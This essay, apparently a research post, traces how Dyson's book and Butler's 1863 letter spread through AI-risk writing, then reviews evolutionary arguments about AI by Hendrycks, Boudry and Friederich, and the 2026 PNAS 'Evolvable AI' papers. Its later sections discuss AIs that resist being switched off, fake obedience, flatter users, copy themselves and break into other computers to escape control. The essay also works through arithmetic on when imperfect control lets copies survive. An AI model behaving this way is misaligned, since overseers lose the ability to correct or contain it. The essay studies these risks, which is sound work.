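Osborne cites Dyson, but his entry contains several errors. He calls the letter "Darwin Amongst the Machines" instead of "Among", and quotes Butler as writing that machines were "gaining ground on us every day". Butler wrote, "Day by day, however, the machines are gaining ground upon us". Osborne also gives Butler's age as 28, when he was 27, and says that *Erewhon* includes the letter as a chapter, although Butler rewrote and greatly expanded it for the novel. Some of these errors could be Dyson's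 and some Osborne's, and comparing the entry with Dyson's three pages would show which.

The writer Nicholas Carr said on his blog, Rough Type, that he had long known Butler's letter "mainly through quotations in George Dyson's excellent book". He then came across the full text online and posted it for his readers. Any line of Butler's that he quoted before then would probably have been secondhand. Afterwards he could quote the same line from the full text, and nobody could have told that he first read it in Dyson. We know only because he mentioned it, and most writers have no reason to mention where they first read a quotation.

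Carr's copy of the letter also seems to contain a mistake. Near the beginning, Butler lists the earliest kinds of machine and then goes one step further back, to "the lever itself". Carr's copy starts the list with the wedge, but the text that the journal ZMK reprinted in 2018 starts it with the lever. The ZMK text is almost certainly right, since "the lever itself" makes little sense unless Butler has already mentioned the lever. Carr also misdates the letter to 1865, the year the enlarged version appeared in the Reasoner. A later writer who makes both mistakes probably used Carr's blog or the same online copy as Carr, so the mistakes would not be evidence that the writer relied on Dyson.

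Margulis's 1998 review of Dyson's book for Times Higher Education contains a better marker. She quotes Butler as "awestruck at the development of the vast mechanical world", but his letter has "almost awestruck at the vast development of the mechanical world". She also omits a clause about men "bound down as slaves" to tend the machines, without marking the omission. Since she was reviewing Dyson, she probably took these lines from him, though the changes may be her own. Butler didn't write "the vast mechanical world", so a later writer who attributed the phrase to him would almost certainly have got it from Dyson or Margulis.

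### Muehlhauser's timeline

Muehlhauser, who posted on LessWrong as lukeprog, was then running the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His timeline has thirteen dated entries, from Butler in 1863 to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in 1993. In each one he credits somebody with a new idea about AI as a possible catastrophe.

Muehlhauser quotes three extracts from Butler's letter. In the first, Butler says that we are creating our own successors and will become the inferior race. Muehlhauser then skips nearly half the letter and quotes part of a sentence predicting that machines will "hold the real supremacy over the world". The last extract is Butler's call for war to the death, which Muehlhauser ends at "no quarter shown". All three extracts match Butler's wording.

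The half that Muehlhauser skips includes the passage about the horse and the dog, the kind treatment Butler expected from the machines, and the machines' dependence on us. He also stops just before Butler's claim that, if we can't destroy the machines, we must already be slaves. The timeline's excerpt therefore makes Butler seem like a frightened man with a drastic plan, and its readers wouldn't guess that he thought captivity might be quite pleasant.

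Muehlhauser made these cuts because he wanted to record warnings and remedies. His heading for the entry includes the words "relinquishment of machine technology recommended", and Joy had also called his remedy relinquishment in 2000. This shared word may be the timeline's closest link to Dyson's book, but the link runs only through Joy's essay, which quoted the book.

The table below compares the lines three people chose from the letter. Margulis's extracts are a rough guide to the lines Dyson uses, although reviewers also pick lines of their own. The third column is from Hale (2025), *In 1863, Samuel Butler Predicted AI Would Rise*, a news article written after Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, shared the letter on X.

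| Passage in the letter | Margulis | Muehlhauser | Hale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awestruck at the development of machines | Yes | No | No |
| Creating our own successors | No | Yes | Yes |
| We shall be the inferior race | No | Yes | Yes |
| The horse and the dog | No | No | Yes |
| Machines are gaining ground upon us | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machines will hold the real supremacy | No | Yes | No |
| War to the death | No | Yes | No |
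| The mischief is already done | No | No | Yes |

Margulis and Muehlhauser quote none of the same passages, but this is only weak evidence that he wasn't using Dyson. Suppose she had picked two of these eight passages at random and he had picked four. Of the 28 pairs she could have picked, six contain none of his four passages, so the two writers would have had no passage in common about one time in five.

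Muehlhauser and Hale have two passages in common. If they had picked four and five at random, they would have shared two and a half on average, so there is no sign that Hale copied him either. (The online encyclopedia entry that many people find when they look up the letter is no help with this comparison, since at present it prints no extract from it.)

There is slightly better evidence that Muehlhauser worked from a full text. In the previous post in his series he quoted only the passages about successors and supremacy. He added the call for war in the timeline, so he or one of his assistants must have gone back to a source for more. Dyson's book could be that source, since it may quote all three passages, but a copy of the whole letter is the simpler explanation.

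For von Neumann, Muehlhauser lists the 1948 lecture and the 1949 Illinois lectures, and adds that a collection of von Neumann's papers on computing reprints the Illinois lectures. That collection, which has nothing to do with Dyson, is a plausible place to find the passage about machines whose growth in complexity becomes "explosive".

Dyson is not among the 35 entries in Muehlhauser's reference list, but this is only weak evidence that he didn't use Dyson's book. None of the entries is a work of history, so he apparently listed the works that contained the ideas, not the places where he had read about them. The list also omits two works he quotes at length, one by Cade (1966) on an arms race for intelligent machines and a 1982 paper by Good on machine ethics, so he could easily have left out a book that had only pointed him to a work he quoted.

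We can infer even less from the absence of Hobbes and Barricelli. Muehlhauser says he left out ideas that concern only the possibility of AI, such as those in Turing's 1950 paper. Hobbes gave no warning about his artificial man, nor did Barricelli about his numerical organisms, so Muehlhauser would have excluded them even if he had known Dyson's book well.

The people Muehlhauser includes are better evidence. Butler, Turing and von Neumann are central to Dyson's story, but most of the others belong to a different one. Several are novelists or playwrights, such as Čapek and Jack Williamson, whose 1947 story *With Folded Hands* has robots that protect people to the point of lobotomising anyone who resists. Muehlhauser's history looks much more like Taylor and Dorin's than like Dyson's, although theirs came out several years after his.

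He also removed the best evidence of influence in his own material. He quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that machines will take control, but ends the extract with an ellipsis in place of Turing's reference to *Erewhon*. The omitted words are the only place where someone in the timeline says he had read an earlier person in it. Without them, Butler and Turing appear as two separate entries 88 years apart.

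When another LessWrong user, Wei Dai, doubted that the timeline had been worth the time, Muehlhauser replied that it could help people estimate how often others reach conclusions about AI risk independently. Secondhand quotations are a serious problem for such an estimate. If ten writers quote Butler and all ten found him in Dyson, they are evidence of only one independent discovery.

Muehlhauser may not have known the answer himself. In the same reply he said that he relied heavily on research and editing assistants, and that most of the time spent on the two historical posts wasn't his. One of the assistants may have been the first to read the letter for the project.

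### Kurzweil and the later books

Kurzweil recommended Butler's letter in print a year before Joy's essay. He included it in the long list of suggested readings at the end of his 1999 book, which he had given Joy to read before it came out. He lists the letter as part of a 1923 edition of Butler's Canterbury writings under the name of AMS Press, a firm that reprinted old books. He therefore knew of a source for the letter other than Dyson. He may not have used it, though, since he could have taken the entry from someone else's notes, and Dyson's book had been out for more than a year.

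In his next big book on the subject, there is less to compare. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), calls technology "another form of evolution" in the epilogue, without mentioning Butler or Dyson there. The mathematical appendix has no use for either of them. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge about how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. If *V* is computing power and *W* is knowledge, then:

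V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it. The equations contain no variation, inheritance or selection, so they do not describe machine evolution in Butler's or Dyson's sense, although the epilogue uses the word "evolution". The four kinds of evidence apply to quotations. When a writer puts a general idea in his own words, there is usually nothing to match against a source.

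Seven other books remain to be checked, both for citations of Dyson and for where their passages from Butler, Turing and von Neumann come from:

- Moravec's *Robot* (1999)
- James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013)
- Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014)
- Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019)
- Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020)
- Émile Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023)
- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares

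Six of the seven books came out after Muehlhauser's timeline, so it could be a source of secondhand quotations, though it doesn't show how these writers worked. Its extracts would be easy to recognise, since someone who skips from "the inferior race" straight to "the time will come when the machines", and then to the call for war, has probably been reading Muehlhauser. A mistake in his previous post would also identify a borrowing. The post ran Turing's 1951 prediction together with a passage from the 1950 paper and dated both 1950, which he corrected in the timeline.

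### Finding the originals without Dyson

Butler's letter was reprinted at least three times, so it was never really lost. According to an editor's note in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, Henry Festing Jones included it in *The Note-Books of Samuel Butler* in 1912, which had a London and a New York publisher. In 1914 it appeared in the collection of newspaper pieces that Project Gutenberg now offers. The Press printed it again on 5 December 1935, the day after the centenary of Butler's birth, and called it the most notable of his contributions to the paper.

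Lewis Mumford, an American critic of industrial society, discussed the letter in an argument about modern technology before Dyson did, in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). Joost Rekveld has described on his website how reading Mumford led him to the letter. If a later writer and Dyson cut the letter in the same place, both may have been following Mumford.

The full text then became free online. Project Gutenberg first posted Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* on 24 May 2001, and the National Library of New Zealand has put old issues of The Press online. The library uses software to transcribe the scanned pages, which introduces some errors that it invites readers to correct. In the 1935 article, for example, the heading about ideas "later developed in Erewhon" became "later developed IX Erewhon". Such errors help in tracing copies, because nobody would make them by hand.

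In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the chapter of their history that covers Butler, Taylor and Dorin quote his letter directly from the newspaper. They give the newspaper's page numbers and reproduce its front page, where the letter starts. In original sources, they also found an earlier comparison between living things and technology. In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray asked readers of The Atlantic to imagine that boats could breed. Owners would keep the best boat for each purpose, the old ones would wear out, and the first simple boat would give rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. Gray gave no warning about machines, so he would not have qualified for Muehlhauser's timeline, but a history of machine evolution could start with him instead of Butler.

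Turing's and von Neumann's texts were even easier to find. Turing's 1950 paper is one of the most widely reprinted in the philosophy of AI, and its references include Butler. Burks's edition of von Neumann's Illinois lectures came out three decades before Dyson's book.

Writers are more likely to have taken their quotations from Dyson in the first few years after his book came out than in the later AI risk books, unless the later authors had kept old notes. Between 1997 and 2001, somebody who wanted to quote the letter usually had to find an old book in a library or use Dyson's, which was new, well reviewed and on sale. By the time Muehlhauser wrote, a writer could find the letter with a search engine.

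### The title as a label

The book may have passed on the habit of referring to Butler's ideas about machines by the title of his letter, an influence that comparing extracts can't detect. Turing directed his readers and listeners to *Erewhon*. Muehlhauser begins with the letter and mentions the novel only in brackets. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the dangers of AI, lists "Butler's Darwin Among the Machines" alongside *Frankenstein* and Asimov's laws of robotics, as if it were equally well known.

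The label even appears on passages that are not in the letter. One online forum has a set of quotations titled "Darwin Among the Machines" and dated 1863, but the text comes from *Erewhon*, published nine years later. There, machines "will rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us", whereas in the letter Butler writes of their "beneficent rule". The compiler had evidently read some Butler but used the wrong title, perhaps because it was the one they associated with him.

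Dyson's book is an obvious possible source because it brought the title of Butler's 1863 letter into bookshops and reviews. Even people who never read the book could learn about the letter, because the summary in WorldCat, a catalogue shared by thousands of libraries, says the book takes "both its title and its outlook" from it.

But there are other reasons to prefer the letter. It is nine years older than the novel, which matters to anyone looking for the first warning. It is short enough to paste into a blog post, and it says in a few pages what takes three chapters in *Erewhon*. It also has a very good title. Someone could test Dyson's influence by counting how often writers mentioned the letter and the novel in connection with computers before and after 1997. If mentions of the letter began to rise with Mumford, or only once the text was free online, that would be evidence against it.

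Maria Popova's 2022 essay on Butler in The Marginalian shows how hard such influence is to trace. She quotes all eight passages in the table, along with long stretches of *Erewhon*, and does not mention Dyson. Yet she knew his work, since her site had published a piece about his *Analogia* the year before. Her text of the letter has a pair of commas around "by all sorts of ingenious contrivances" that Muehlhauser's, Carr's and Hale's texts all lack, so she probably used a different copy. Checking pages 24–26 of Dyson's book would show whether his text has the commas too.

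## Do today's evolutionary arguments about AI descend from the book?

Today's evolutionary arguments about AI probably don't descend from the book, at least judging by citations. People who argue that AI could evolve out of human control mostly took the idea from evolutionary biology, where it was clearer than in Dyson's book. But they now ask some of the same questions he asked in 1997.

### One runaway machine or a crowd

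AI risk writing contains two different accounts of how machines could displace people. One is Good's intelligence explosion, in which a single system improves itself until nobody can catch up with it. In the other, there are many systems and none is far ahead. Companies and governments copy whatever works, drop what doesn't, and leave a few more decisions to machines every year.

Someone worried about a runaway machine will ask what goals it has and whether its makers can contain it. If the worry is instead about many competing systems, one well-behaved system isn't very reassuring, because a worse-behaved one may sell better.

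Dyson's book, like Samuel Butler's 1863 letter, concerns many machines rather than one. But Dyson expected those machines to merge into a single organism that includes people, whereas most later writers expect them to displace people.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has done most to develop the crowd account. In an appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he contrasts it with the older account. He compares a population of AIs to living things, whereas others compare an advanced AI to an optimiser. He is less worried about one AI suddenly wiping us out than about people slowly becoming a "second-class species".

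### Why competition might favour selfish machines

The argument's premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

For the first premise, Hendrycks uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Wherever they hold, natural selection operates, whether or not anything is alive:

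1. **Variation.** Individuals differ. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds.
2. **Retention.** Each version resembles the one before. Developers don't have to copy a system exactly, because reusing its data or design is enough.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. People copy and imitate the AIs that are cheaper, more accurate or harder to do without.

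He gives web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer had Microsoft's monopoly behind it and still died out, and its replacement runs on the same underlying technology as its rival, Chrome. This closely resembles Dyson's account of IBM's software.

In the second premise, Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions that kill another male's cubs are selfish in this sense, and so is a program that makes itself hard to switch off. He imagines one company telling its agents not to break the law, and another telling its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so on average they will do better, and other companies will copy them.

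His best evidence that things are moving this way is the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers replaced such programs with systems that learn for themselves because these worked better, even though they are much harder to understand.

Lewontin's conditions are weaker than they look, though, and the equation behind them shows why. The biologist George Price worked out how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are exact, his equation reduces to:

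Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies each individual leaves, and the bars mark averages. Suppose half of a population of agents break rules when doing so benefits them (*z* = 1) and half never do (*z* = 0). If each rule-breaker leaves three copies and each rule-follower two, the covariance is 0.25 and the average number of copies is 2.5, so the rule-breakers' share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. After ten generations it is about 98%. If customers instead prefer the rule-followers, so that each rule-follower leaves three copies and each rule-breaker two, the rule-breakers' share falls to about 2% after ten generations.

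All three conditions hold in both cases. They guarantee that something will evolve, but the direction depends on who does the copying and what they like. Hendrycks writes that once the conditions hold, the only open question is how intense the pressure will be. But the direction of the pressure is also open, and the second premise has to establish it.

As a remedy, Hendrycks draws on Hobbes and proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that, with human help, would band together against any member trying to seize power. This is closer to Hobbes than Dyson's Leviathan is, since its job is to keep the peace by force. But the group would have to depend on people somehow, or it might turn against them. Hendrycks compares the arrangement to corals and the algae that live inside them, and doubts that it would last, because advanced AIs would get little from us and would work faster alone. Dyson's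 partnership between people and machines, like Butler's, rests on machines needing people, and neither Dyson nor Butler gives a reason for the partnership to continue if that need ends.

### Dogs, cats and customers

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but say that dogs do too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and kill or refuse to breed the ones that bite. Natural selection "favours" selfishness only when nobody is choosing which variants reproduce. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection.

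They test for domestication by asking who controls reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and left slightly altered copies of itself. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, so AI systems lack the clear lines of descent that selection acts on.

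A domesticated AI may still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill.

Hendrycks had already answered part of this. He says a company that must keep up with its rivals has little freedom to choose, so its choices amount to natural selection. That is a fair point about a company, but the market it has to please is also made up of people, and governments set some of the rules. Aviation is highly competitive, yet deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years. Hendrycks cites aviation to show what regulation could do for AI, while Boudry and Friederich cite it to show that competition need not be dangerous.

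A harder objection is that an intelligent AI might work out what its breeders want and fake it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This defends their claim about natural selection but doesn't make anyone safer, and they concede that after a catastrophe it would be small consolation to learn that natural selection was not to blame.

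They are also the only people in this debate known to cite Butler. They quote his predictions about machine supremacy and about the horse and the dog, and count him among the early writers with loose ideas about evolutionary progress. This is a little unfair, since his idea that people select machines for their usefulness is more or less their own argument. However, his letter puts humans in the dog's place, as the ones who end up domesticated.

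Their reference gives the letter's date, 13 June 1863, as a volume and issue number, "13(1863)". A citation database is much more likely to make that sort of mistake than someone reading the newspaper or Dyson's book.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, asked Hendrycks for a formal model instead of verbal arguments. He wanted the model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and that they can write contracts rewarding an AI for doing what they want, as they do with employees. Cowen noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

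Cowen's request was reasonable. In terms of Price's equation, he was saying that the covariance might well have the opposite sign. But a useful model would need at least two traits, because an AI can please its users by serving them or by flattering them. Hendrycks discusses the second possibility. If people reward an AI for saying what they already believe, AIs that flatter will be copied more, and users will be happy with the result.

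### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), a warning by two Hungarian evolutionary biologists and a Belgian AI researcher. One of the biologists, Eörs Szathmáry, had written a standard work with John Maynard Smith on the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of complex cells. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and people lose control. According to the paper, selfish replication in such an environment reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

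This is nearly the distinction between tame and feral, but the PNAS paper does not present the breeder scenario as very reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Farmers bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that did not affect the farmers' ability to control them. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system escape.

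This is the best reply to the comparison with dogs, although it isn't decisive, since developers also select for obedience.

The authors also want human control over the reproduction of AI to be absolute, because partial control will select for AI that evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. That seems too strong. Suppose each copy of a program tries to copy itself ten times, and defenders catch 95% of the new copies. Each copy then leaves an average of 0.5 surviving copies, and the line soon dies out. If defenders catch only 80%, each copy leaves two, and after ten generations there are about a thousand. Imperfect control can therefore work as long as each copy leaves fewer than one survivor on average. But each survivor could produce a variant that is harder to catch, so it would be unwise to keep the average only just below one.

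Boudry replied in PNAS and, at more length, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He agreed that writing on AI risk neglects evolution and that feral AI would be a grave threat, but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had exaggerated how close it was. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that AI systems have already copied themselves without anyone explicitly asking them to, and have broken into other computers to do it. They concede that this is not yet evolution, which would also need copies that vary and go on copying over many generations. They add that breeders can judge an AI only by its behaviour, so rare and catastrophic faults may get through the tests.

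Much of this dispute is about distance, and there is no agreed way to measure it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds and for assessments that cover both a model and the whole system around it. The average number of surviving copies would be an obvious measure to include.

According to the PNAS paper, AI can pass on traits it has acquired, and it can improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations. This would have delighted Butler, who was wrong to think that animals evolve by cunning but would have been right about AI. The subject is now respectable enough that the subtitle of *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists Darwinian, Lamarckian and "agent-directed" evolution in AI together.

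### Replicators from random code

The idea in the other half of Dyson's book, that life and mind arise by merger, has also been revived. The best-known experiment in this revival comes from Google. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs took up about eight megabytes, some 1,600 times the memory Barricelli had to share.

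The computer picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, and runs the result as a single program. It then cuts them apart and puts them back. The programs use a modified version of the programming language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, but they are enough for a program to read and overwrite both itself and its partner. Nothing scores or rewards the programs.

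In 40% of runs, a program that copied itself over whatever it met appeared within 16,000 rounds, and its copies took over. The researchers could detect this by compressing the memory, since thousands of copies of one program compress far better than random data. One of the replicators they examined wrote its copy backwards, but the copy still worked because the program read the same in both directions.

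Replicators also appeared without random mutation and in other programming languages, including the machine code of a real microprocessor. They did not appear in a language called SUBLEQ, where the shortest replicator anyone has written by hand is much longer. This fits von Neumann's idea of a complexity threshold, since random code is less likely to reach a higher threshold.

The Google experiment goes further than Barricelli's in one important way. Barricelli's rules specified when the computer should copy a number. The Google programs had an instruction for copying one byte, but a way of copying whole programs had to arise by chance.

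The researchers thought at first that replicators arose mainly because programs interacted and rewrote themselves. Two years later, with a better detector, the same Google team corrected this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, compared the interacting programs with plain guesswork:

| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in pairs | 5 million |
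| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful value added | 94,000 |

With a sensible mix of ingredients, guessing was much faster. The team also blocked mergers, which they defined as copying together bytes that no program had copied together before. Replicators still appeared, but no longer took over. (This is partly because a replicator's own first copy can count as a merger.)

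So the experiment gives little support to the idea that life begins by merger. It doesn't address Barricelli's main claim, that merger makes simple replicators more complex, and Knierim and colleagues still think biology relies heavily on recombination. Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) gives merger a much larger role than they do, and treats people and AI as partners in the latest merger. It is the closest recent book to Dyson's in outlook.

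Biologists make the same comparison. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes research on whether humans and AI could become a single "evolutionary individual", as separate microbes once became complex cells. It lists our growing dependence on AI among the early signs of such a merger. This is Dyson's collective organism, defined in a biologist's terms, and the researchers think governments can still influence the outcome.

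### Where the ideas came from

The table shows whom these writers name. For the PNAS authors, it covers only their short reply to Boudry, and for the 2024 Google paper, only the introduction.

| Work | Dyson, Butler or Barricelli? | Forerunners named |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | None | Lewontin, Dawkins, Dennett, Good |
| Boudry and Friederich | Butler | Lewontin, Dawkins, Dennett |
| Müller and colleagues | None | Hendrycks |
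| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | None | Walter Fontana; the Tierra, Avida and Coreworld experiments |
| Knierim and colleagues | None | The 2024 Google paper |

Hendrycks and his critics both draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), published two years before Dyson's book, describes natural selection as a procedure that works in any material. Since Dennett and Lewontin were available, nobody needed Dyson for the idea that machines could evolve, so the resemblance to his book fails Skinner's test for influence. Later writers can get the idea from Hendrycks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, has a section that draws heavily on his paper, and the PNAS paper also cites him. The Brighter Side of News report *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* goes further back, but only to a century of fiction.

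The Google team's history of self-copying programs covers the experiments of the 1980s and 1990s. The team mentions the parasites that appeared in Tierra, a world of competing programs from around 1990, but not the ones Barricelli had seen in 1953. Barricelli's admirers do cite the modern biologists. Ashford and colleagues list a 2016 paper that Szathmáry co-wrote on how evolution can learn, so there is at least some connection between the two groups.

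### What Dyson has said since

In *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), Dyson gave Barricelli his own chapter and asked whether we are using computers to copy and improve our genes, or computers are improving us so that we copy them better. Boudry and Friederich argue that the genes' point of view adds nothing for this kind of question. One could equally say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people by giving the dogs floppy ears, but we already know why people breed spaniels.

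The same thought shapes the two middle epochs of *Analogia* (2020): the industrial, when machines began to make other machines, and the digital, when codes began to copy themselves. Butler had wanted to see machines make machines, and Barricelli worked at the start of the digital epoch.

Dyson had anticipated the argument over tame and feral AI a year earlier, in his 2019 talk on AI that evolves in the wild. He said he was interested in wild AI, not the domesticated kind that companies were trying to sell. The PNAS paper proposes controls on replication, whereas Dyson wanted to observe wild AI and didn't propose to do anything about it.

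He also had a different idea of what it means to lose control. In "Childhood's End", Dyson describes how a live traffic map, once enough drivers follow it, goes from measuring traffic to directing it, although nobody planned that. A company decides every detail of how such a map is copied and updated, so the map counts as tame by Boudry and Friederich's test, even though drivers go where it sends them.
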